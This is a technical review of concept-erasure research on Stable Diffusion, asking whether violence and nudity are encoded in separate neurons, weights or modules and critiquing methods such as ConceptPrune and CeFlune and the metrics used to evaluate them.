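# Whether violence and nudity are encoded in separate neurons of a diffusion model

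## What it would mean for two concepts to use separate neurons

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most research on unsafe pictures uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's developers kept the images that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. The model can therefore produce pictures of naked bodies and bloody fights, sometimes from prompts that ask for neither.

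Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Some erasure methods begin with localisation, which means searching for the part of the network that produces the concept, and then delete that part. A developer can delete violence this way without damaging nudity, or the reverse, if the two concepts depend on different weights, but not if they depend on the same ones.

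### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training starts with a real image, x₀. The training program mixes random noise ε into it:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t shrinks as the step t grows, so at late steps the image is almost entirely noise. A network called the denoiser receives the noisy image and learns to predict the noise in it. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the clean image.

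To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the denoiser many times, often 50, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers (embeddings). Stable Diffusion uses CLIP for this, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the model exaggerates the difference, which pulls the picture towards the prompt. If the user supplies a negative prompt, the prediction made with it replaces the no-prompt prediction, and the picture moves away from whatever the negative prompt names.

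In Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent and then enlarges it again; some newer models use a transformer instead. Either way it contains attention layers and feed-forward layers. Self-attention passes information between different places in the picture. Cross-attention passes information from the prompt's embeddings to each place. A feed-forward layer then processes each place on its own, in two stages:

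h = σ(W₁z), output = W₂h

Here z is the layer's input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16 of these layers, and *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) searches them for the weights to delete.

### Weights, neurons, modules and directions

A neuron is one entry of h, and its value for a given input is its activation. A weight is one number in a matrix. The entry of W₂ in row i and column j, for example, connects neuron j to output i. A module is a whole linear layer, such as all of W₂. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Chavhan and colleagues call single entries of W₂ "weight neurons", so the "skilled neurons" their method deletes are weights in the sense used here.

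The same network can appear to separate two concepts or combine them, depending on whether we compare weights, neurons or modules. Suppose neuron 7 has a strong weight to output 1, which matters for bare skin, and another to output 2, which matters for blood. A procedure that selects weights will assign the first to nudity and the second to violence, so the two concepts will share no weights. A procedure that selects neurons will assign neuron 7 to both concepts, and one that selects modules will assign the entire layer to both. Silencing neuron 7 would remove both concepts, even though deleting one of these weights would remove only one.

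The inference does work in the other direction. If two concepts use different neurons in a layer, the weights leading out of those neurons are different too.

A direction is a pattern of activation across many neurons that represents one concept. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, nudity might raise both by one unit, which makes its direction (1, 1). Violence might raise the first and lower the second by one unit, which makes its direction (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so any method that picks out responsive neurons will select the same two neurons for each. But the directions are perpendicular, since 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and a later layer can measure nudity without picking up any violence. A network may even represent more concepts than it has neurons if the directions are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition.

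A direction is easy to compute from examples. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of safe descriptions, subtracts the average for unsafe ones, and rescales the result to length one. This direction lies in the embedding space of a separate CLIP-style model that scores the pictures, so it isn't evidence about the denoiser, but the same method works on a denoiser's activations.

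### What "disjoint" can mean

The output of a localisation procedure is a mask, the set of weights, neurons or modules that it selects for a concept. It usually gets there by comparing the network's behaviour on prompts with the concept and prompts without it, the calibration prompts. The standard measure of how far two masks A and B coincide is the Jaccard overlap, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

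J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap runs from 0, when the masks share no members, to 1, when they are identical. Two masks of 100 neurons that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. In the neuron 7 example, the overlap is 0 if we count weights and 1 if we count neurons.

Calling a violence mask and a nudity mask disjoint may mean that they share no neurons. It may also mean that they share no more neurons than chance would produce, which is a weaker claim, since two masks of 100 neurons picked at random from 1,000 will share about ten. Or it may mean that deleting the neurons in the nudity mask stops the model from producing nudity but not violence, and deleting those in the violence mask has the reverse effect. Neuropsychologists call this last pattern a double dissociation. If only the first deletion has the expected effect, nudity may simply be easy to disrupt, while violence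 survives any small deletion.

An overlap of zero is trivially no more than chance. No other inference between these claims is safe.

Two masks can share no neurons and still fail the surgical test, because deleting one concept's neurons can weaken the other concept. For example, one neuron might supply all of the nudity signal and 40% of the violence signal, while a second neuron supplies the other 60% of the violence signal. A procedure that keeps only the top neuron for each concept would select two different neurons, so the measured overlap would be 0. Deleting the nudity neuron would still remove 40% of the violence signal. Real procedures use this kind of cut-off, so a neuron that matters to violence can fall just below it and be left out of the violence mask.

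The surgical test can also succeed when the masks overlap. Suppose both masks include a neuron that fires for any human figure, and the network has a spare that does the same job. Each mask also contains one neuron used only for its own concept. Deleting either mask then removes only that concept, because the spare still handles human figures. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the masks share one of their three neurons, an overlap of 0.33, which is far above chance in a layer of a thousand neurons. Conversely, masks that share only the ten neurons expected by chance could still fail the test, since any of those ten might matter. The overlap between two masks therefore doesn't determine what deleting them will do, or vice versa.

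### What counts as violence and what counts as nudity

Many studies take their prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set that Schramowski and colleagues built by searching Lexica, a public collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. They searched for 26 keywords and phrases, took up to 250 prompts for each, and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates. Each prompt belongs to one or more of seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

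The categories are rough. The "violence" category contains whatever the searches for "violence", "violence acts", "suffering" and "humiliation" returned, so it could include a picture of grief. "Bodily fluids" is classed under shocking images. The "sexual" category mixes nudity with sexual acts.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated one image for each I2P prompt and asked three experts to label it. By majority vote, 15.5% of the images showed nudity and 10.1% showed violence. They also found significant inconsistencies in I2P's own labels. A calibration set taken directly from the I2P violence category would therefore contain a lot of non-violent material.

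Researchers usually measure nudity with NudeNet, which detects and names exposed body parts in an image. How strict the measure is depends on which parts they count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Kumar and colleagues count eight kinds of body part, each above a confidence threshold of 0.6, and report 646 detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P. More than half of these (342) are feet, bellies or armpits. Two papers that both report a fall in "nudity" may therefore be describing different changes, although both count something visible that a second person could check.

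Violence has no comparable detector in common use. Researchers mostly rely on Q16, a classifier introduced in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022). It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire about datasets, which covers whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. Q16 is CLIP further tuned on 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. It flags images as inappropriate if they resemble those with low ratings. The low-rated concepts include harm, but also inequality, degradation and discrimination, and Schramowski and colleagues warn that the classifier may reflect the raters' norms.

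So Q16 does not detect violence specifically. Kumar and colleagues report that, on unmodified Stable Diffusion, it flagged 46.3% of the images from violence prompts and 60.2% of those from sexual prompts. That is hard to reconcile with *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which warns that Q16 performs poorly on explicit nudity because its training images contain very little of it. Either way, a change in the Q16 score cannot show which of the two concepts a deletion has affected. Q16 also flags some harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues, who combined it with NudeNet, put the false positive rate at about the share of images still flagged after their strongest intervention, which was 14% for violence prompts and 6% for sexual ones.

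Another weakness of NudeNet and Q16 is that both often classify the meaningless noise from a broken model as safe, as Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. This matters directly for double dissociation because a deletion that wrecks the denoiser can look like one that removed a concept, unless someone also checks that the pictures still show the rest of what the prompt asked for.

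Violence is a looser category than nudity. Nude pictures all show a nude body, but violent ones may show blood, a gun, two people fighting or a corpse, which do not look alike. Chen and colleagues tested how well single words cover each theme by using one word as a negative prompt and counting how many unsafe images disappeared for prompts about other words in the same theme. "Nudity" removed 80% of the unsafe images for prompts about "sex", all of them for "seductive" and 60% for "genitalia". "Violence" removed 89% for "corpse" but only 39% for "blood". Narrower words covered less of a theme; "weapons", for example, removed every unsafe image for weapons prompts but none for fight prompts. The team needed only "nudity" to cover the first theme, but both "violence" and "blood" to cover the second. They also noticed that "blood" tends to produce horror images when the scene has no fight.

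The percentages look like counts out of twenty or fewer, so small differences mean little, though a difference between 0% and 100% is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment also works through the prompt, so it doesn't show which neurons are involved.

Nudity also varies somewhat. Kil and colleagues split sexual content into nudity, explicit acts and suggestive poses, much as they split violence into blood, brutal actions and weaponry. A looser concept is not always harder to remove. In Chen and colleagues' results on I2P with the short keyword lists, ESD-u, which retrains the denoiser, removed 72% of the nudity and 15% of the violence. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each denoising step without changing any weights, removed 68% of the nudity and 84% of the violence.

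Because violence is a loose category, a mask computed on weapons prompts might overlap little with one computed on corpse prompts. If so, a small overlap between the violence and nudity masks would be unremarkable, since masks for different kinds of violence would overlap no more than that.

No published study appears to have compared a nudity mask directly with a violence mask in a diffusion model, so every answer relies partly on evidence about other concepts or from language models. One position is that violence and nudity depend on separate neurons, or at least separate weights, which a developer can find and delete independently. Another is that both depend largely on shared parameters, so removing one concept will weaken the other. The third is that they occupy separate directions spread over the same neurons, so the concepts can be separated, but not by deleting neurons.

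## The case for separate neurons

The best support for the view that violence and nudity use separate neurons comes from ConceptPrune, a method that removes a concept from a diffusion model by setting a small group of weights to zero. If the model then stops drawing naked people but still draws everything else, the obvious explanation is that it needed those weights for nudity and for little else. Chavhan and colleagues tested the method on nudity, five painters' styles, ten kinds of object and gender, and concluded that neurons in diffusion models often specialise in particular concepts. They never tried it on violence.

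The argument that violence and nudity are encoded in separate neurons is therefore an extrapolation. If nudity, Van Gogh's style and chain saws each depend on a few weights of their own, violence probably does too.

### How ConceptPrune selects weights

The method involves no training. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. One pair consists of the target prompt "a photo of a naked person" and the reference prompt "a photo of a person", and other pairs use other words for people. Both runs in a pair start from the same random noise, so any difference between them comes from the word "naked". The program runs 50 denoising steps and records the activations in the denoiser's feed-forward layers.

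It then reduces each neuron's activations at each step to one number, the norm: square every activation, add up the squares over all prompts and all places in the picture, and take the square root. Call neuron j's norm n_j on the reference prompts and n*_j on the target prompts. The weight W_ij, from neuron j to output i, gets two scores:

S_ij = |W_ij| · n_j (reference)

S*_ij = |W_ij| · n*_j (target)

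This formula comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, since removing them hardly changes a layer's output. ConceptPrune goes after the highest ones. At a given step, a weight enters the mask if it meets two conditions:

1. S*_ij is in the top k% of row i, which holds all the weights leading to output i.
2. S*_ij is greater than S_ij.

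The first condition alone would select weights that matter for any photo of a person, clothed or not. The second should filter those out.

Finally, the method takes the union over the early steps, so a weight that meets both conditions at any of the first ten steps (nine for nudity) stays at zero for the whole run. Chavhan and colleagues chose ten by looking at test images, because using fewer steps missed some of the relevant weights and using more damaged the pictures. They tried values of k between 0.5% and 5% and kept the one that best balanced removing the target with retaining everything else, which was 2% for styles and objects. For nudity, the paper gives 1% in its list of settings but 2% beside the same result in another table.

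The second condition is weaker than it looks. Both scores contain the same |W_ij|, so for any weight other than zero it cancels:

|W_ij| · n*_j > |W_ij| · n_j  ⇔  n*_j > n_j

The weight drops out, so the remaining test depends only on the neuron, and all the weights leading out of neuron j pass or fail together. The test requires no minimum difference, so a neuron whose norm rises from 1 to 1.001 passes. The size of the weight matters only in the first condition, where it counts equally for every concept. A very large weight will therefore tend to enter the mask of any concept that raises its neuron's norm at all.

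The norm also favours concepts that cover more of the image. In an invented example, a picture has 1,000 places. One neuron fires at 2 in the 500 places showing bare skin, and another fires at 2 in the 20 places showing blood. The first has a norm of √(500 × 4), about 45, and the second has a norm of √(20 × 4), about 9. The blood neuron is just as selective, but the weights leading out of it score a fifth as much and are more likely to fall outside the top k%. ConceptPrune may therefore be better at finding the weights for a naked body than those for a wound or a knife.

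### One row worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions interact. Four weights lead from four neurons to the same output, and the rule keeps the top two.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Norm on reference prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm on nudity prompts | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm on violence prompts | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
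| Reference score | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Nudity score | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Violence score | 1.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Weights 1 and 2 have the highest scores for nudity, and both exceed their reference scores, so the nudity mask is {1, 2}. For violence, the top two are weights 1 and 4, which also exceed their reference scores, so the violence mask is {1, 4}. The masks contain three distinct weights between them and share one, a Jaccard overlap of 1/3.

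Neurons 2 and 4 fit the hypothesis that nudity and violence are encoded separately. Neuron 2's activity triples for nudity and does not change for violence, while neuron 4 shows the reverse pattern. Weight 1 is in both masks because it is large and both kinds of prompt slightly raise its neuron's activity. Most of its contribution is unrelated to either concept, since it supplies 0.90 of the row's total score of 1.70 on the reference prompts. Deleting it would mainly damage ordinary pictures of people.

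The overlap also depends on k, the number of weights the rule keeps. If we keep only the top weight, both masks are {1}, so the overlap is 1 and neither mask includes the specialised neurons. If we keep the top three, weight 3 ranks highly enough but fails the second condition, and the overlap returns to 1/3. A mask comparison therefore needs to cover several values of k. A high overlap under ConceptPrune's rule could come from a few large, general-purpose weights rather than from anything violence and nudity have in common.

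### What happened to nudity

Unmodified Stable Diffusion produced nudity for 796 of the 4,703 I2P prompts. After the deletion it did so for 47, a reduction of 94.1%. ESD, which retrains part of the denoiser, reduced the number by 88% in the same comparison. Across the concepts that Chavhan and colleagues plotted, the masks covered between 1% and 3% of the weights in the pruned layers, or about 0.12% of all the weights in the model.

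The denoiser still seems to work after pruning, so NudeNet probably isn't just passing noise as safe. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, re-ran ConceptPrune to compare it with their own pruning method. They checked picture quality on 30,000 ordinary captions using FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. FID barely changed, going from 14.04 to 14.11.

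Deng and colleagues' re-run found a smaller effect on nudity than Chavhan and colleagues did, though. The number of exposed body parts fell by 80% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 743 to 148) and by 87% in version 1.5 (from 718 to 94). Some of the gap must come from how the two groups counted, since Chavhan and colleagues counted pictures and Deng and colleagues counted body parts, including feet and armpits.

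The nudity mask affected body parts unevenly. In version 1.5, detections of female breasts fell from 283 to 25, but detections of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 11. In version 1.4, the male figure rose from 7 to 9. The male counts are small, and the I2P prompts evidently produce far more naked women than naked men, so the difference may be noise. But it fits the idea that a "nudity" mask mostly masks female nudity, and that even with nudity, the tidier of the two concepts, some parts can survive when others are removed.

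#### Where the deletion works best

Chavhan and colleagues tried the same kind of pruning in other parts of the model. Pruning the second feed-forward matrix, W₂, worked much better than the alternatives, and pruning the text encoder had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that the concepts are in W₂. The most active neurons in that layer also had clearly different norms on the target and reference prompts, a difference they did not see elsewhere.

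Deng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own scoring rule. The table shows the drop in nude pictures for the first team and the drop in exposed body parts, calculated from the counts, for Deng's team.

| Where the weights were deleted | Chavhan and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix | 94.1% | 96% |
| First feed-forward matrix | 67.8% | 92% |
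| Cross-attention values | 46.2% | 68% |
| Cross-attention keys | not scored | 83% |
| Text encoder | 9.1% | not tested |

(Cross-attention uses "keys" to decide which words matter at each place in the picture, and "values" to carry the information from those words. Chavhan and colleagues did not score the keys because deleting weights there visibly distorted objects and textures.)

The two teams agree on the best place to prune, but the rest of the second column weakens the claim that nudity is stored in W₂. Deng and colleagues removed most of the nudity by pruning any one of the sites they tried, including self-attention, where pruning the values cut detections by 74% and pruning the keys cut them by 72%. Information about nudity has to travel from the prompt through many layers to the picture, and pruning at any point along the way can stop it. A successful deletion shows that the selected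 weights lie on that route, but not that they are the only set that does.

Several different nudity masks may therefore work well enough. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) looks for a concept's weights in cross-attention. It generates an image of the concept, measures how well the image matches the concept's name, and computes how much that match would change with a small change in each weight of the query, key and value matrices. (Queries come from the picture, and the layer compares them with the keys.) It calls the weights with unusually large effects "concept neurons". A violence mask and a nudity mask might share no weights in W₂ and still coincide in the key matrices, so any claim that the two concepts use separate weights has to specify the layer.

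*A Single Neuron Works* (2025) erases nudity by changing one neuron in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many learned ones. The activations here are the prompt's embedding, so the result is evidence about how nudity is represented in the text, not about which of the denoiser's neurons produce it in the image.

#### How much nudity survives

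If the model could draw nudity only with the deleted weights, no prompt could bring it back. Chavhan and colleagues tested this with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses full access to the model to search for slightly altered prompts. It recovered nudity in 64.8% of attempts. The attack succeeded much less often on deleted objects: 34.0% for parachutes, 21.7% for churches, 16.1% for tench (a fish) and zero for garbage trucks.

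The result is respectable for an erasure method that doesn't retrain the network, but it is a problem for a claim about localisation. Attempts to get around UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, succeeded 93.2% of the time. Deng and colleagues report almost the same result for their own method, 61.7%, after it had cut the detections on I2P from 743 to 32. In both cases the deletion blocked the route that ordinary prompts take but left much of the ability to draw naked bodies elsewhere in the network. Nobody has checked whether the network uses those surviving weights to draw violence.

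### What happened to everything else

If nudity has separate neurons, removing it should leave other concepts intact. Chavhan and colleagues tested this kind of separation on ten object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They deleted one class at a time, generated 500 pictures per class and used an image classifier to identify the objects. On average, the classifier recognised the deleted object in 1.7% of its pictures and the other nine objects in 85.9% of theirs. With ESD, it recognised the other objects in only 66.9% of their pictures.

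Deng and colleagues report an average of 90.3% for the unmodified model, though they used version 1.5 and these tests used version 1.4. On that rough comparison, deleting one object lowers the scores for the others by about four points. But the measurements themselves vary by more than that. For four of the ten deletions, Chavhan and colleagues give a different preserved-class figure elsewhere in their paper, between 5 and 14 points away from the first. After they deleted English springer spaniels, the other classes scored 80.1% in one table and 93.7% in the other.

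The ten objects, which include a church, a chain saw and a tench, are also an easy test because they look so little alike. When Chavhan and colleagues deleted English springers, a few related dog breeds disappeared as well, which they list as a limitation. Violence and nudity fall somewhere between these two cases. They are different themes, but both require the model to draw human bodies, often with exposed skin and in unusual poses. We therefore can't tell from the object results whether deleting one would leave the other intact.

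Painters' styles would be a better comparison, since Monet's and Van Gogh's are more alike than a church and a fish. Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to delete Van Gogh's style, then measured how well pictures in the style of four other painters still matched their prompts. The average score was 30.2, against 30.3 for UCE. ConceptPrune therefore did about as much damage as UCE, but they give no score for the unmodified model on this test, so we can't tell how much damage either method did.

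### The tests that run in both directions

Every test so far has deleted one concept and measured the effect on the others. Chavhan and colleagues twice came close to a double dissociation, which also requires a second deletion with the opposite effect.

In the first test, they reversed the second condition and deleted "unskilled" weights, those that score higher on the reference prompts than on the target prompts. With "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" as the target and "a cat" as the reference, deleting the skilled weights should remove the style and leave the cat, and deleting the unskilled weights should do the opposite. The example pictures roughly fit this pattern, but the paper doesn't report how many pictures the team looked at or how often the method worked.

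In the second test, Chavhan and colleagues computed a "male" mask by using prompts about men as the target and prompts about women as the reference, then swapped the two for a "female" mask. Deleting the male weights turned pictures of men in various jobs into pictures of women, and deleting the female weights did the opposite. The success rate across 35 professions was 87%, give or take 12 points. Most failures were in jobs that the model strongly associates with one sex, such as carpenter and secretary, and in some of those the person vanished from the picture.

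Chavhan and colleagues call this a compelling discovery of gender-specific neurons. The effect on the pictures is a real finding, but the difference between the two masks' weights is much less of one, because the rule guarantees it. At any one step, a neuron's norm can't be higher for men than for women and also the reverse, so no weight can enter both masks. A weight can still enter both unions if its neuron's norm is higher for men at one step and higher for women at another. The skilled and unskilled weights are disjoint for the same reason.

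The choice of reference prompts matters when running ConceptPrune on violence and nudity. Suppose a neuron has a norm of 5 on nudity prompts, 4.9 on violence prompts and 1 on prompts about ordinary people, so it serves both concepts. If each concept is the reference for the other, the rule assigns the neuron to nudity alone, and the two masks would be disjoint at every step for any network. If ordinary people are the reference for both, the neuron is eligible for both masks, and zero overlap would be some evidence that the concepts use separate neurons.

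### Deleting several concepts at once

ConceptPrune can also remove a list of objects together, by computing a mask for each and deleting every weight in the union. Chavhan and colleagues report 7% accuracy on the deleted objects and roughly the same picture quality as UCE. This might look like evidence that the masks are separate, but the union works just as well if they overlap heavily. Two masks of 100 weights have a union of 200 if they are disjoint and 120 if they share 80, and deleting either union removes both concepts. To tell the two cases apart we need the size of the union as well as the size of each mask:

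|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B|

The paper doesn't give the size of the union, but it warns that erasing a very large number of objects may degrade the pictures.

Deng and colleagues found damage to other objects after using ConceptPrune to delete only five of the ten. The classifier had recognised the remaining five in about 94% of the unmodified model's pictures, and afterwards it recognised them in just over half. Recognition of gas pumps fell from 94.7% to 22.5%, while for French horns it stayed fairly high, at 84.0%. None of the remaining objects is closely related to a dog or a fish, two of those deleted.

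Their explanation is that a union collects weights that the model uses for pictures in general. They designed their own method around that problem. Like ConceptPrune, it compares prompts with and without a concept and deletes single weights in W₂, but it scores them differently. The score has an extra factor for how closely the neuron's activity follows the output it feeds, which filters out neurons that are active without contributing much. The contrast between prompts is also stricter:

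score = max(0, μ_c − μ_b − σ_b)

Here μ_c is the weight's mean score on prompts with the concept, μ_b its mean on the base prompts, and σ_b its standard deviation on the base prompts. A slight rise in the score no longer counts if the score varies that much across the base prompts. The method then averages over the denoising steps, counting both how strongly and how often a weight responds. It keeps the weights that rank highly both in their own row and in the whole layer.

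In the four-weight example, suppose weight 1's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 on ordinary prompts, and ignore the extra factor. Then 1.08 − 0.90 − 0.20 is below zero, so weight 1 scores zero for both concepts. If the other weights vary little, the masks shrink to {2} and {4} and the overlap falls from 1/3 to 0, though the network hasn't changed. A supporter of separate neurons could reasonably argue that ConceptPrune's rule is too crude and makes concepts look more entangled than they are.

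The method also counts how many masks each weight belongs to and spares the weights that most concepts share. For ten objects, the masks contained 207,571 different weights. Deng and colleagues left in place the 1,348 that belonged to at least six masks. When they removed these weights too, the model's CLIP score, which measures how well its images match ordinary captions, fell from 31.42 to 28.32. When they spared them, the score was 29.46, and accuracy on the deleted objects rose only from 1.6% to 1.9%. Fewer than 1% of the selected weights therefore accounted for over a third of the drop in CLIP score and contributed almost nothing to the erasure.

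A supporter of separate neurons can use this result to explain a partial overlap between the masks. The shared weights would be ones the model uses to generate images in general, included in the masks by accident, and each concept would still have its own weights.

The full count gives mixed support for that reading. About 79% of the selected weights belonged to only one object's mask, and the other 21% belonged to two or more. If the masks were random and of the sizes that Deng and colleagues recommend, at most about 6% of the selected weights would belong to two or more.

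### From nudity to violence

Neither team computed a mask for violence. Deng and colleagues localised only two unsafe concepts, "naked" and "sexual", and found that deleting the weights for either one was enough to remove explicit content. They don't report how much the two masks overlap. Studies in this field commonly test nudity alongside styles and objects. *ActErase* (2026), which replaces activations during generation instead of deleting weights, also tests all three.

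A supporter can still argue that small masks should be nearly disjoint unless something makes them select the same weights. If a nudity mask and a violence mask each cover 3% of a layer and are unrelated, they will share about 0.09% of its weights by chance, an intersection over union of about 0.015.

The masks for violence and nudity could overlap even if separate neurons encode the two concepts. Large weights tend to enter every mask, as weight 1 did, and both concepts involve human bodies. The choice of prompts can also add unrelated weights. Adding "naked" to "a photo of a person" changes little else, but "a photo of two people fighting" differs from "a photo of a person" in the number of people, their poses and probably the setting, so a mask computed from that pair would include weights for all of these. "A photo of two people talking" would be a better reference.

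Pruning also assumes that a small set of weights encodes violence. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of erasure methods, warns that pruning relies on strong assumptions about localisation. ConceptPrune's results partly support those assumptions for nudity. Violence is a less clearly defined category, so it may not have its own small set of weights.

The method of Deng and colleagues would provide a specific test of the claim. It keeps any weight that appears in at least 60% of the masks, which with only two concepts means any weight in both. The weights it deletes for nudity would therefore not overlap with those it deletes for violence. If the two concepts depend on separate weights, deleting either set should still remove its own concept and leave the other intact.

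## The case for shared parameters

A picture of a bar fight and a picture of a life-drawing class both contain faces, arms and light falling on skin. The denoiser can use the same weights to draw these in both pictures, so violence and nudity must share many of its parameters. The stronger claim is that they also share parameters beyond those needed to draw any person. If so, a developer will struggle to delete either concept without weakening the other.

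### Neurons that serve several concepts

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, ran into this possibility while studying why erased concepts come back. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a copy from which ESD had erased a concept. Both models received the same prompts for that concept, and the team looked for the neurons whose activity had fallen most. A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional block, so it has a separate value at every place in the picture. Its score is the sum of the sizes of those values in the original model, minus the same sum in the erased model:

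ρ = average of (Σ|z_original| − Σ|z_erased|)

If a neuron's values add up to 900 in the original model and 100 in the erased model, ρ is 800. The five neurons with the highest ρ in each layer are the "concept neurons". This method compares two models on the same prompt, unlike ConceptPrune, which compares two prompts in one model.

The concept neurons were more sensitive than other neurons to adversarial prompts, which are altered to bring back an erased concept. ESD had lowered these neurons' activations, and the adversarial prompts raised them again.

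Yang and colleagues learned a mask over individual weights rather than deleting whole neurons, because a neuron whose activity drops when nudity disappears may also serve related concepts, or something as general as colour or material. The mask multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers to satisfy ESD's objective while the original weights stay fixed, and then any weight whose number is 0.5 or less is set to zero. For nudity, this deleted only 0.0012% of the weights, roughly a hundredth of the share that ConceptPrune deletes. Detections of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts fell from 817 to 19.

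They also tried deleting neurons as a comparison. After erasing nudity with ESD, they silenced the top concept neuron in each layer, and FID rose from 14.32 to 17.31, which means that ordinary pictures got worse. With the weight mask instead, FID was 13.60. They suggest that the neurons were also used for things other than nudity.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Silencing a neuron removes every weight leading out of it, which is far more than the weight mask removes. The team doesn't report the effect of silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If that also raised FID by three points, the result would show only that silencing whole neurons reduces image quality. FID on ordinary captions also doesn't measure whether the neurons' other functions included violence.

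The definition of a concept neuron also depends on ESD. A neuron may become less active because it helped to draw naked bodies, or because ESD damaged it by accident. The method might barely work for violence. ESD-u removed little of the violence in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the original and erased models would mostly draw the same violent pictures.

This study is also consistent with separate weights, as in the example of neuron 7, where the two concepts shared a neuron but not a weight. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to avoid deleting neurons and offer mild support for deleting weights.

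### Overlap between whole modules

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of overlap between concepts in a diffusion model. Its erasure method, CeFlune, first selects whole linear layers, which the paper calls "Unit Neurons" and this report calls modules. The idea comes from brain scanning, where researchers record a person's brain activity during a task and at rest, then look for regions where the two recordings differ. In CeFlune, a prompt such as "parachute" serves as the task and an empty prompt serves as rest.

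At each generation step, the method computes one number from the values entering a module and one from the values leaving it. The module's response is the second minus the first. For a list of values h, the number is

ψ(h) = f · Σ|h_n| / √(Σh_n²)

where f is the share of entries that are not practically zero. The list (3, 4) gives 7/5, or 1.4. Doubling it to (6, 8) gives 1.4 again, while (5, 0) gives only 0.5. So ψ measures how evenly the activity is spread over the entries, and ignores how strong it is. If the concept prompt doubled every value in a module's output and changed nothing else, the response would stay the same.

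The responses over all the generation steps form a trajectory, which Li and colleagues average over 60 random starting points. They then test whether a module's trajectory under the concept prompt and its trajectory under the empty prompt have a significant rank correlation, meaning that their high and low points tend to fall at the same steps. A module with a significant correlation counts as unresponsive. The mask consists of the modules without one. (If that leaves fewer than two modules, the method adds any with a significant negative correlation.)

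The procedure selected six modules for parachutes and six for churches. Six is 2.27% of the modules in the model, which implies a total of about 264.

Li and colleagues repeated the localisation for 40 concepts in seven categories on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and computed the Jaccard overlap for every pair. Concepts for buildings overlapped heavily with each other, while the overlap within other categories varied. Some pairs from different categories also shared modules, with overlaps of up to 0.71.

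If both masks in such a pair contain six modules and share five, their union has seven, and the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. Chance can't explain an overlap that high, because two random sets of six modules out of 264 would share only about 0.14 of a module on average. It is also not far below the average of 0.83 that the team got when it localised parachutes twice, once with 50 starting points and once with 60.

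The overlap of 0.71 doesn't tell us how much the masks for violence and nudity overlap. It is the highest overlap between categories, and forty concepts make 780 pairs, so it is a poor guide to a typical pair. Li and colleagues mainly test erasure on six concepts, which include nudity but not violence, and their discussion of the overlaps mentions neither concept. A direct comparison of the two masks still seems to be missing.

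Using an empty prompt as the reference probably increases the overlaps. The empty prompt names no subject, so a module that responds to any named subject could enter the masks for parachutes, churches and everything else. ConceptPrune guards against this with reference prompts such as "a photo of a person". If we localised violence and nudity against an empty prompt, modules that help to draw people could enter both masks, and we would learn little from the overlap beyond the fact that both concepts involve people.

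The correlation test can also misclassify modules. Suppose a module's response is 1, 2, 3, 4 over four steps with the empty prompt and 11, 12, 13, 14 with the concept prompt. The concept has a large effect, but the steps keep the same ranking, so the correlation is perfect and the module stays out of the mask. With 50 steps, a correlation of about 0.28 is enough to exclude a module. A module can also enter the mask regardless of the concept, because its trajectories are too noisy to correlate with anything.

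#### Why modules can overlap when weights don't

Even a perfect measurement of module overlap would not show whether two concepts share weights, because they could have a module overlap of 1 and a weight overlap of 0. The six parachute modules contain 11.17 million parameters, an average of about 1.9 million each. A mask covering 2% of a module that size would contain about 37,000 weights, so fifty such masks could fit in the module without sharing any.

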